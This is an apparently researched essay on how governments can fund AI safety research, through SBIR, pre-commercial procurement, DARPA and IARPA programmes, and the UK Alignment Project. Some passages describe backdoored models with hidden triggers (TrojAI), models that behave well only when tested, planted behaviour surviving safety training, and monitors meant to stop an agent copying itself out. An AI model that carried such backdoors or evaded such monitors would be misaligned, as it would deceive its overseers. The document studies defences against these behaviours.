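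Natural faults, which nobody planted, are the hardest to include in a test. For example, a model might learn during training to behave well only when it detects a test. Testers have no reliable collection of such models, so they have to use planted faults as a substitute. Regulators also relied on a substitute when they judged the new pneumococcal vaccines largely by the antibodies they produced, but they could do so because trials of the earlier vaccine had linked antibodies to protection. Nobody has shown a similar link between finding planted faults and finding natural ones. Until someone does, a government could reasonably promise to buy a detector of planted faults, but it would probably do better to fund research on natural faults directly.

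Published ideas for an advance commitment on AI safety are less detailed than this. A commenter on Stan's Effective Altruism Forum post about how to start such commitments said a group was considering one for "AI safety credits", but didn't say what a credit would measure. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* proposed large rewards for safety breakthroughs, but these are closer to prizes, since nobody would have to supply the result to customers afterwards. A £100 million British scheme includes a challenge on managing the risks of AI agents, according to ITPro's *Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services*, but it pays small companies upfront, so the government carries much of the risk that the research fails.

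## Research contracts for small firms and pre-commercial procurement

The US government has paid small companies upfront for research since 1982, through its Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme. The best evidence on the programme comes from a study of the Air Force, which ran two kinds of contest at the same time. Companies that won money for their own ideas later got more military contracts, private investment and patents than similar companies that narrowly lost, but those funded for a project the Air Force had specified did no better than the narrow losers. This is discouraging for a government that wants to choose the direction of research. However, the study measured how the companies fared rather than how the technologies developed, so the Air Force may still have got research it wanted.

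### How the American programme works

According to *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs* (Myers, Lanahan and Johnson, 2025), a federal agency with an external research budget above $100 million must spend 3.2 percent of it on the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, or about $3.5 billion a year across the government. A smaller programme, Small Business Technology Transfer, adds about $0.5 billion and requires companies to work with a research institution.

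A company qualifies if it has fewer than 500 employees and is majority-owned by US citizens or permanent residents. The typical winner is four years old and has five employees. Companies first apply for a Phase I award of up to about $300,000 to test whether an idea is feasible. Phase I winners can then apply for a Phase II award of up to about $2 million, usually to develop and demonstrate a prototype.

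Phase III has no dedicated funding, so an agency that wants the finished product pays from its ordinary budget. The agency can buy from the company without holding another competition, and it is not allowed to share the company's technical data with competitors. A company that does well on a small research award can therefore hope for a much larger sale.

Some agencies, including the National Institutes of Health, often make SBIR awards as grants. The Defense Department and NASA mostly use contracts, which tend to include more detail about the technology the agency wants. Even a company with a grant has a reason to stay close to its original plan, because it will usually want a Phase II award from the same agency.

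Agencies could match the $125 million a year of public funding identified earlier by spending less than 4 percent of SBIR money on AI safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic have too many employees to qualify for SBIR awards. The program could pay small firms to build tests and tools, but frontier developers would still decide whether to use them.

### The lapse and the new law

Congress has to renew SBIR every few years, and it let the programme's authority expire on 30 September 2025. Agencies then made no new awards for more than six months. On 13 April 2026 President Trump signed a law that extends SBIR and STTR to 30 September 2031, according to the Small Business Administration's *Administrator Loeffler Applauds SBIR-STTR Reauthorization* (2026). By June the Air Force Research Laboratory was awarding research contracts again, as Host (2026) reported in *What SBIR/STTR Reauthorization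 Means for AFRL Contracts*. Agencies may carry SBIR money left over from fiscal 2026 into the next year, but a company with five employees can't easily wait six months for a contract.

The law also creates larger "strategic breakthrough" awards of up to $30 million, according to Mondaq's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse*. A company must match the award with an equal amount of new money from private investors or government sources outside Phases I and II. At the Defense Department, at least a fifth of the matching money ($6 million for a $30 million award) must come from other department funds, and a senior purchasing official must commit to putting the product in the department's spending plans. A company with a new way to test AI models might struggle to get the funding or the commitment unless a military programme needed that test.

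From fiscal 2027, agencies will also limit how many proposals a company can submit. The limits target "SBIR mills", companies that win many awards but produce little that anyone uses.

### The British and European versions

Britain's version is the Small Business Research Initiative, which the government now calls Contracts for Innovation. A public body describes a problem and pays several companies to study possible solutions, then pays the most promising ones to develop prototypes. Larger companies can apply too. British departments do not have to set aside a fixed share of their research budgets for it, and the programme has stayed much smaller than the American one. In 2013 the government planned to raise the value of the programme's contracts from £40 million to £200 million a year within two years, but it missed that target.

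The European Commission set out its method, pre-commercial procurement, in 2007. Companies design a solution, build a prototype, and then test a small first batch, and the buyer drops the weaker companies between stages. For example, a group of hospitals might pay six companies for designs, three for prototypes and two for tests on their wards. The companies normally keep the patents and can sell the product elsewhere. In return, the buyer pays less for the research and can use the results without a licence fee.

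A hospital group that then wants to buy the product in large numbers usually has to hold a new competition, open to companies that took no part in the research. This protects the buyer from depending on one supplier. But a company that did the research may still lose the sale, so it has less reason to invest its own money than an American company that can hope for a Phase III contract.

According to the Commission's reviews of the purchases it helps to fund, small and medium-sized companies win most of the contracts, a much higher share than in ordinary public purchasing. The reviews do not compare the winners with similar companies that lost, so they cannot show how much of the research the winners would have done without the contracts.

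### Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers

Companies that win research awards are usually stronger than companies that lose, and would probably have grown faster even without the money. A regression discontinuity design avoids this bias by comparing companies close to the award line. Suppose 40 companies apply and the agency can afford 15 awards. The 15th-ranked company scores 71 and the 16th scores 70. A one-point difference is weak evidence of which company is better, and a different evaluator might have reversed the order. If companies just above the line do much better afterwards than companies just below it, and outcomes otherwise change smoothly with the score, the award is the likely reason.

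*The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) gives the general formula. The effect at the line is the jump in the average outcome divided by the jump in the probability of receiving the award. When everyone above the line wins and nobody below it does, the jump in probability is 1, so the effect is the difference in average outcomes. If 90 percent of companies just above the line and 10 percent just below it received awards, the jump in probability would be 0.8. A 4-point difference in the percentage of companies with patents would then mean that the award raised the chance of a patent by 5 percentage points.

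This method works only if nobody can move a favoured company above the cutoff. It measures the effect only on companies near the cutoff, which may differ from the effect on the best applicants.

Comparing winners with losers can also understate how far a government has steered research, because it misses changes that the competition causes in both groups. For example, a company might hire a specialist to compete for a contract on testing AI models, lose, and carry on with the work anyway.

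Sabrina Howell, an economist at New York University, used the method in *Financing Innovation* (2017) to study the Energy Department's SBIR awards, with data on more than 7,000 companies that applied between 1983 and 2013. A Phase I award, worth about $150,000, roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from about 10 percent to 19 percent. It also increased patents and revenue. The effects were larger for companies that were short of money, and Howell concluded that the awards helped mainly by paying for prototypes rather than by convincing investors that the company was good. The much larger Phase II awards achieved far less per dollar.

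### Open and specified topics at the Air Force

The Air Force traditionally told SBIR applicants exactly what it wanted. For one topic, it requested an electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 the Air Force also began running open topics, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. Phase I awards paid about $50,000 for three months of work on open topics and about $150,000 for nine months on specified ones.

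Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, compared the two kinds of contest. Their main sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award before. The researchers followed these companies until January 2023. Both kinds of contest used the same review process. Several government evaluators independently scored each proposal for its technology, team and commercial potential, and the available money determined the cutoff for awards. The researchers found no suspicious cluster of companies just above the cutoff, and companies on either side of it had similar histories.

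| Effect of winning on the chance of each outcome | Open topic | Specified topic |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department contract outside SBIR | up 11.4 percentage points | no clear effect (estimate: down 8.6) |
| Venture capital | up about 12 points | no effect |
| A patent | up 8.9 points | possibly lower |
| A highly original patent | up 7 points | no effect |
| More SBIR awards | no effect | probably higher |

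The exact numbers are uncertain. In a 2022 summary of the research, Howell and colleagues estimated that an open award raised the chance of venture capital funding by 5.4 points, less than half the later estimate. The later version leaves out companies that had won SBIR awards before. The estimated effect on military contracts also grew between versions, from 7.5 to 11.4 points, and the researchers urge caution about its size. But open awards did better in every version. The study appeared in 2025 in the Journal of Political Economy, a leading economics journal. Jason Rathje, one of the four researchers, works for the Air Force.

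Leaving the topic open probably matters in itself, though open topics may also have done better because they attracted different companies. More of their applicants already had venture capital, for example. To separate the two explanations, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 companies that had applied for a specified topic and later applied for an open one. Winning an open award raised these companies' chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points. An earlier version of the study, from 2023, also examined two other reforms that brought in startups but kept specific topics. It found no benefit from winning those contests, though the samples were small.

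Their explanation is that companies know about uses for their technology that the Air Force does not. A company can adapt something it is already developing for private customers, then show investors that the military is interested. Anduril, a military technology company, got its first government contract through an open topic in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in contracts by the end of 2023. But Anduril already had venture capital and was building military products, so it might well have won Pentagon contracts without a small SBIR award.

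The difference in topics may also explain why Howell found benefits at the Energy Department, whose topics were less narrow than those the Air Force specified. The Energy Department also relied less on repeat winners. In 2019 about half of its winners had not won in the previous three years, compared with a quarter at the Defense Department.

Other agencies have followed the Air Force. By the end of 2022, seven of the 11 agencies in SBIR had open topics, and Congress had told every part of the Defense Department to offer them, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*.

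### What the result means for a buyer with a direction in mind

The Air Force got better results by giving up some control over the subject, but a government that wants research on AI safety cannot simply copy that approach. If an agency invited any useful idea about AI, most companies would probably propose products that already had paying customers and would tend to leave out the safety research that customers do not pay for. The government has the most reason to fund that research.

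The study does not show that specified topics failed to produce the research they asked for. It counts a company as successful if it later won any other Defense Department contract, even for a different technology. A company that developed a good replacement for silver paint but won no further contract would count as a failure. Howell and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the military cannot use an SBIR technology without a later contract. That makes sense for aircraft parts, but a method for finding concealed faults in AI models could be useful as soon as a company published it, even if the company never won another contract, raised venture capital or filed a patent.

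In their 2022 summary, Howell and colleagues say that specified topics may have benefits they did not observe, so they cannot be sure that switching entirely to open topics would be best.

A buyer could also specify the problem but leave the method open. Howell and colleagues measured how much proposals varied within each specified topic, using the proposals' text. In the third of topics where proposals varied most, winning had a better effect on the number and quality of a company's patents than in narrower topics. An agency interested in concealed faults could ask companies to find them by any method, rather than to build a particular kind of detector. It would still choose the direction of research without having to guess which technique will work. However, this evidence comes from patents and does not show that the Air Force got better solutions to its problems.

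Economic theory gives some reason to think that small companies could do this work. Myers and colleagues argue that such companies are best suited to projects that are cheap, risky and easy to specify. Successful projects often produce measuring tools. One SBIR company, Picometrix, developed an instrument for checking the seams between panels on the F-35 fighter. Companies tend to invest too little in such tools, as they do in public benchmarks for AI models, because information is hard to charge for. But a safety test for AI may be much harder to specify than an instrument for measuring the width of a seam.

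Small AI companies may also have better options than government contracts. Myers and colleagues expect AI to make it easier for small companies to enter profitable commercial markets, which would make government work less attractive to them. A $2 million award might direct the work of a five-person instrument maker for two years, but it would have less influence on AI researchers whom a frontier developer wants to hire.

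### Whether public money adds to private research

Economists call it crowding out when a company responds to public research money by spending less of its own on research, and crowding in when it spends more.

Early findings on SBIR conflicted. The economist Josh Lerner matched winners with similar companies and found in 2000 that the winners grew much faster over ten years, though mostly in areas with a lot of venture capital. In the same year, Scott Wallsten found that each dollar of SBIR money displaced about a dollar of the company's own research spending. Neither Lerner nor Wallsten had the evaluators' scores that later allowed Howell to compare companies that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost.

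Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied much larger sums in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, using data on industries in many developed countries and on companies in France. Governments may give more research money to industries that are already growing, which would make the money look more effective than it is. The economists therefore used changes in defence research budgets, which depend largely on military and political events, to predict how much public money each industry would receive. They found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to roughly 4 to 6 percent more privately funded research, depending on the version of the paper. Research employment also increased, so the money did not just raise researchers' pay.

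Those percentages translate into different dollar amounts in different industries. Suppose the government funds $100 million of research in an industry and companies fund $400 million. At 5 percent, another $10 million from the government would bring in $20 million of private money. If companies were spending only $50 million, it would bring in $2.5 million. The same percentage should not be used to predict an enormous response from AI companies, which already spend vastly more on research than governments do, because few of the industries in the data had such a small government share.

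The prospect of later sales seems to be part of the reason for crowding in. According to Howell and colleagues' summary of work by Sharon Belenzon and Larisa Cioaca, American research contracts lead companies to invest more of their own money because the winners may later sell to the government without competition. If that is right, the European rule that separates research from later purchases involves a trade-off, because a buyer who insists on a new competition may pay less for the product but attract less private research beforehand.

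Dirk Czarnitzki, Paul Hünermund and Nima Moshgbar studied ordinary purchases rather than research contracts. A 2009 German reform clarified that public buyers could require innovation. The researchers found that contracts with such requirements increased companies' sales of new products and services, mostly through modest improvements rather than products new to the market. Such requirements may therefore help to spread existing ideas, much as the Californian cities' building rules did.

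Research contracts can also affect companies that do not receive them. Some American states add their own money to SBIR awards and others don't, so similar companies in different states can receive different amounts. Myers and Lanahan used these differences in a 2022 study and found that for every patent SBIR winners produced, other companies produced about three more by building on the research.

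Myers and colleagues offer another, much rougher measure of the programme's return. Between 2000 and 2021, past SBIR winners received $2.70 in other federal contracts for every dollar of SBIR awards. This ratio is the programme's return only if the companies would have won none of those contracts without SBIR. The Air Force study makes that hard to believe, since winning an award on a specified topic did not raise a company's chance of getting another military contract.

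### Why more research can still be the wrong research

Most of these studies measure how much research companies do or how well they perform. A government that wants safer AI also needs to know what the research is about, because the total amount of research can overstate or understate the effect on safety research.

Suppose a company spends $10 million a year of its own money on research, including $2 million on testing its AI models for dangerous behaviour. The government then gives it a $3 million contract for more of this testing. The table uses invented figures to show two ways the company might respond.

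| $ million a year | Before the contract | Private research rises | Private research falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing, paid by the government | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Safety testing, paid by the company | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Other research, paid by the company | 8 | 11 | 5 |
| All private research | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| All safety testing | 2 | 3 | 5 |

When private research rises, the company uses the contract to replace the $2 million it was spending on safety, moves that money to product development and adds another $1 million. The government has paid $3 million for only $1 million of extra safety testing, even though an economist would call this crowding in. When private research falls, the company takes staff off product development to do the government's tests. The government then gets all the safety testing it paid for, but an economist would call this complete crowding out because total research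 is still $10 million.

A programme that displaces private research dollar for dollar, as Wallsten found, could therefore still change the direction of research a great deal, while one with the effects that Moretti and his colleagues found might hardly change it. Neither study divides private research by its purpose, so neither can show how much the direction of research changed.

Some evidence suggests that SBIR does influence the direction of research. Myers and colleagues found that SBIR companies' patents were much more likely than those of other small companies to build on the inventions of the largest defence contractors, which fits the Pentagon's practice of asking for improvements to existing weapons. SBIR companies also received almost eight times as much money from federal contracts as companies that had raised early venture capital. However, companies that already wanted to work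 on weapons or sell to the government were probably more likely to apply.

Myers and colleagues argue that future studies should follow ideas rather than companies, and estimate how much more likely a technology is to exist because the programme funded it. Myers and Lanahan partly do this by comparing technologies that received more SBIR money with those that received less. They measure progress only by patents, which would not work well for AI safety, where researchers mostly publish papers, tests and code. Somebody would have to collect these and decide which were about safety, preferably before the government awarded any contracts, to provide a baseline.

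## American defence and intelligence programmes on AI reliability

Since 2017, two American research agencies have paid outside teams to work on three problems close to AI safety: explaining a model's decisions to its users, finding faults deliberately hidden in a model, and using AI to repair software. Researchers were already studying all three. The agencies brought in more people and gave them common tests, but much of the work had to wait for models that private companies built for other reasons.

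The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is part of the Pentagon, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) is its counterpart for the intelligence services. Each agency chooses a problem, funds several teams for a few years, and then closes the programme. This funding lasts much longer than a first small-business award.

### Explaining models to their users

DARPA called for proposals for its Explainable AI programme in August 2016. By then the most accurate AI systems had become too complicated for their users to follow. An intelligence analyst who received a recommendation from one could not tell whether it had a good basis. The research ran from May 2017 to 2021. DARPA hired eleven teams to build systems that could explain their decisions, and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory led the evaluation.

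In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the programme's aim as letting users understand AI systems and trust them appropriately. More trust does not always make users more accurate. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases. If its explanations lead an analyst to question ten of the wrong answers, and she corrects six of them, she is right 86 times. If the explanations are so persuasive that she accepts every answer without checking, she trusts the system more but is right only 80 times.

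For this reason the teams measured whether people understood the system and did their task better, as well as whether they liked and trusted it. The psychology team's literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), has a chapter on how to run such tests. DARPA had also asked that team for a computational model of how explanation works, which proved too ambitious.

DARPA first planned to test all the systems on common problems. It later let the teams work in many fields and had the Naval Research Laboratory score the design of their user studies instead. The change covered more uses of AI but made it harder to tell which team's explanations worked best.

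About 12,700 people took part in the studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the others worked alone, for example on websites that pay people for small tasks. Matt Turek, the DARPA official who ran the second half of the programme, summarised the findings in a set of slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. He reported that people preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. Explanations were most useful in unusual cases and when the AI was wrong. Explanations that took too much effort to understand could make performance worse. Turek gives no figures for the size of these effects.

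In one study, researchers from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare showed radiologists similar X-rays to explain why an algorithm had or had not diagnosed a collapsed lung. The radiologists became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. The examples apparently helped them understand the algorithm, which does not necessarily lead to better diagnoses.

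A team at the University of California, Berkeley found that methods developed for explanation could improve accuracy, although DARPA had expected explainable systems to be less accurate. The team's technique checked whether an image classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence that it had used in training. Accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on pictures of birds and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on pictures of aircraft, reducing mistakes by 15 and 11 percent respectively.

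Other teams learned more about the weaknesses of AI than about how to explain it. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) report in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that many agents that had learned by trial and error seemed to perform well but were extremely brittle and hard to explain. People also formed wildly wrong ideas of how the agents worked and often held on to them.

### Whether DARPA created the field

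The programme's managers concluded in 2021 that it had been a catalyst for research both inside and outside the programme. The history of the field gives this some support. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of surveys, traces the idea of an AI system that people can understand to 1958 and the abbreviation XAI to 2004, but cites earlier work that found the term became popular after DARPA published its plans. *Explainable AI (XAI) for PHM of Industrial Asset* (2021) describes a sharp rise in web searches for "Explainable AI" since 2016 and a growing number of publications.

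Researchers would very likely have worked on explainable AI without DARPA, though perhaps in smaller numbers and under several different names. Image classifiers had been improving quickly for several years, and in 2016 the European Union adopted a data protection law that started a debate about a right to explanation. LIME, a popular method that explains a single decision by fitting a simple model around it, came out a few months before DARPA's call for proposals. In 2017, China announced a national AI plan that promoted explainable AI.

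DARPA's insistence on user studies spread much less than the term "explainable AI". Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 126, or 0.7 percent, included tests of their methods on people. They chose which papers to read in full by searching for keywords, so they may have missed some tests, but they had expected to find 30 or 40 percent. DARPA could require user studies only from the teams it funded, and testing on people is slow and expensive.

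The problem has become harder to notice since the programme ended, because language models can now write a fluent explanation for any answer, whether or not it describes how the model reached that answer. The Lincoln Laboratory researchers found that people in the field often treat plain-language output as a sign that a system is explainable, without checking whether anyone can use the explanation.

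### TrojAI and hidden faults

IARPA's TrojAI programme dealt with hidden faults that a trigger activates, like those in the earlier example of a promise to buy a safety tool. An intelligence agency that uses an outside supplier's model usually cannot inspect the data or process used to train it, so TrojAI funded methods for examining finished models.

The TrojAI programme started in 2020, and IARPA extended it in 2022. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) lists four research teams, ARM, Peraton and the research institutes ICSI and SRI International, along with researchers from several universities. Four other organisations handled testing: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), laboratories at Johns Hopkins and Carnegie Mellon universities, and Sandia National Laboratories.

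In each round, the testers prepared a mix of sound and faulty models. Each team submitted its detector as a sealed software package, and the testers ran it on models the team had never seen. NIST published the results on a leaderboard that was also open to researchers IARPA did not fund.

The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Over the next four years the testers added models that classified the tone of a text, answered questions, located objects in pictures, played simple games and looked for malicious software. The first round on large language models came in April 2024. In two of the last rounds, teams had to repair faulty models instead of detecting them.

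One of the main measures was the chance that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen faulty model than to a randomly chosen sound one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. This measures only how well the detector ranks models, so a detector that gave every faulty model a suspicion score of 60 percent and every sound one 55 percent would get a perfect 1, but a user who rejected every model scoring above 50 percent would reject the sound ones too. IARPA also used a measure that penalised misleading percentages.

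### What TrojAI's detectors could do

The teams settled on two approaches. The first is to search for statistical oddities in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. This is fast and works best on small models. The second is to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour. This takes much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

In the 2024 language-model round, the best detectors from four teams all scored a perfect 1. The testers then tried them on 12 faulty models that had not met the criteria for the official test. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but a buyer who had seen only the official scores would have been badly misled. In a similar check on a 2023 question-answering round, most detectors' scores fell very little.

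Reese and colleagues report that detectors easily became too specialised in the models of one round, and that teams worked hard to retune them for each new round. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team, which is a reason for a government to fund more than one approach.

The detectors also raised false alarms about models that nobody had tampered with. Some of these models had learned a bad shortcut, such as expecting a cow wherever there was grass, and an attacker could exploit the shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues think some of the methods can therefore help find ordinary safety flaws. This is encouraging for a government that funds research on planted faults in the hope of finding natural ones. But such a shortcut is much simpler than a model's tendency to behave well only when it detects a test.

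Nobody has found a reliable way to remove faults. The teams could weaken many of them, but they could not be sure that a repaired model had none left. Outside the programme, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2024 that standard safety training could leave planted behaviour in a language model.

TrojAI also entered an existing field. Researchers had demonstrated such attacks by 2017 and published an influential detection method in 2019, before the programme began. Reese and colleagues say the field was still at an early stage in 2020 and that TrojAI's collections of test models have since become a research standard. This is the programme's assessment of itself, although they also admit that the programme involved outside researchers less than hoped. At least one other programme, DARPA's Explainable AI, used TrojAI's models. A Carnegie Mellon team working for it built a tool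 that helped people spot tampering in the models, and in September 2020 a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors did alone.

The programme also depended on companies releasing their models. Its detectors need a copy of a model's weights, so it could begin work on large language models only after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. It did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters (weights), models that reason at length before answering, or agents that act on their own. Today's frontier models are far larger, and they often reason at length and act as agents. An agency that uses one through a developer's website cannot run TrojAI's detectors on it unless the developer agrees to hand over the weights or run the detectors itself. Despite the perfect scores in 2024, the final report describes large language models as an unsolved security problem.

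DARPA ran a related programme, GARD, on inputs designed to deceive a model, such as a sticker that makes it misread a road sign. Like TrojAI, GARD produced public tools for testing defences. In 2025 DARPA announced SABER, a programme to test military AI systems by attacking them under realistic conditions. Reese and colleagues say that other DARPA and IARPA programmes are meant to continue TrojAI's work.

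### The AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H, the government's health research agency. Teams competed for prizes by building AI systems that could find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help. DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million. The contest used AI to protect other software and did not make AI models themselves safer. It belongs to the part of AI safety research that makes society more resilient, and its results show how far people can rely on AI to find and repair software flaws unsupervised.

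Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final, where the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. A system earned one or two points for an input that proved a flaw existed, for example by crashing the program, and three to six for a repair. It could also earn points for judging whether a security alert was genuine and for linking its findings into a single report. Earlier answers earned more, and wrong answers reduced the score.

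Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the contest's full results in *SoK*. Several of them competed or helped to organise it, but they also examined every finalist's code and DARPA's records.

| Team | Proving flaws | Repairs | Alerts and linked reports | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 142.2 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 66.1 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 54.7 | 210.7 |
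| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 32.6 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 33.8 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 20.7 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won $4 million. Trail of Bits won $3 million and Theori $1.5 million.

The seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). A repair took 45 minutes on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37 percent and repaired 25 percent. The teams improved their systems during that year, but the commercial language models inside them also improved and the tasks changed, so not all of the gain can be attributed to the contest.

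The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had repaired 12.

### What decided the scores

The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge ran for about 143 hours, and the teams could not step in when something broke. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably contributed to the failures of Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems partway through. Lacrosse's main computer ran out of memory and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues think stability explains most of the gap between the teams, so the scores are a poor guide to which team had the best methods.

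The difficulty of the planted flaws was tested with fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program altered inputs until it crashes. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws, and the finalists' systems found 22 of the other 29. Language models were probably a major reason for the systems' success, because they could infer what input a program expected and what a recent code change might have broken.

Repairs were less reliable. A repair may stop the crash without correcting the underlying mistake, or may break something that the automatic tests do not cover. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same flaws to two simpler AI repair tools, experts found that 38 percent of one tool's repairs and 46 percent of the other's were wrong even though they had passed every automatic test. Among the leading teams, 16 percent of Team Atlanta's repairs, 21 percent of Trail of Bits' and 68 percent of Theori's were wrong.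 Theori's high rate was mostly due to a burst of bad submissions on one or two tasks, and it would have finished second without its penalty for inaccuracy.

The scoring rules penalised mistakes lightly. A system that was wrong half the time on a task lost only about 6 percent of its points for that task. This encouraged teams to experiment, but a volunteer who maintains a free program would soon lose patience with a tool whose repairs were wrong that often.

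DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars paid to people who report flaws. The comparison is too favourable to the machines. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives $152 as the cost of each success and $359,000 as the teams' spending on computing and language models in the final, which implies about 2,360 successes. There would have been only about 1,400 if all seven teams had proved, repaired and reported every planted flaw and judged every alert correctly, so DARPA probably counted duplicates. One team, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

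The teams spent $359,000 running their systems in the final, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws the systems repaired. This overstates what a single system would cost to run per repair, because seven teams were paying to look for the same flaws. It also leaves out the cost of building the systems. The prize money alone was about 80 times the running costs.

### What happened to the systems afterwards

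Teams had to agree to publish their systems as open-source software. Four finalists did so on the day DARPA announced the results, and the others were to follow within weeks. DARPA and ARPA-H also offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important real software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That averages $10,000 per flaw, which is within the range companies pay people for the same service.

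Companies that run power stations, hospitals and other critical infrastructure have been slower to use the systems. Theori, which now sells its system commercially, had agreements with fewer than five of them. Some thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others could not get permission to use the technology. The systems also need work before most people can run them. In the final, they ran on clusters of rented computers and cost hundreds of dollars per task. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future contests include a track for systems that small teams could afford.

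Commercial AI models may also overtake the contest's systems. In 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. Contestants told Cybersecurity Dive that their own tools were similarly effective and much cheaper, and one said that a company could spend $50,000 or more on Claude without realising it. The contestants have an interest in promoting their tools, and they gave no direct comparison on the same software.

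Even the contest's systems depended on the large AI companies' models. About 94 percent of what the finalists spent on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Those two companies and Google had also each donated $350,000 in credits to help the teams prepare. DARPA's money influenced what the teams built around the models, but the companies were already improving their models' coding ability because programmers would pay for it.

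DARPA has a better claim to having shaped automated software repair than to having shaped the other two fields, because it had run a similar contest before. DARPA (2016) called its Cyber Grand Challenge the first hacking tournament between machines, and Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won it. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's description of its own system, notes that the contest used simplified programs on an artificial computer system. The machines used methods that predated the contest, including fuzzing. DARPA waited almost a decade to hold another, and by then language models could read real programs.

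The second contest has already led to more research. *PatchIsland* (2026), for example, uses it as the setting for a system that coordinates several AI agents to repair software continuously. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the biggest practical success so far is a partnership between Trail of Bits and the Department of Health and Human Services, ARPA-H's parent department, to find flaws in medical devices. Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system because the software inside medical devices usually comes as machine code, which is much harder for language models to read than the code in the contest.

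## British public funding for alignment research

In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners opened a £15 million fund for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The fund received more than 800 applications, and by February 2026 new contributions had raised the total to £27 million. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), cancelled its largest planned grant because its director expected AI companies to develop the same capabilities anyway. Very little of this money is procurement, but both efforts test how far a modest public budget can steer research.

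### The Alignment Project

AISI asked for research on two questions, which it sets out in *Our priority research areas*. The first is how to prevent AI systems from doing things that endanger collective security, even if they try to. The second is how to design systems that do not try. For example, a monitor that stops an AI agent from copying itself to an outside computer would help with the first, and a training method that makes such attempts less likely would help with the second.

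AISI divided these into narrower questions for particular disciplines, such as information theory and cognitive science, so that researchers from other fields could start with problems they recognised. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* also says that AISI staff deliberately focused on areas they think the AI safety community underrates. The fund was therefore meant to change what people study as well as pay for more research.

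The applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, so at most 7.5 percent succeeded. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to these 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000.

AISI describes three of the projects. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI, and are asking whether a system that deliberately forgets some things would be easier to control. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution, which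 might make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.

It is too early to judge the research. The government announced the awards in February 2026, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* still listed no findings in August. The government had promised a second round for summer 2026, but by August AISI was saying it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. An economist might try a new subject with one grant, but would probably need the prospect of another to stay in it.

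### Whether partners enlarged the fund

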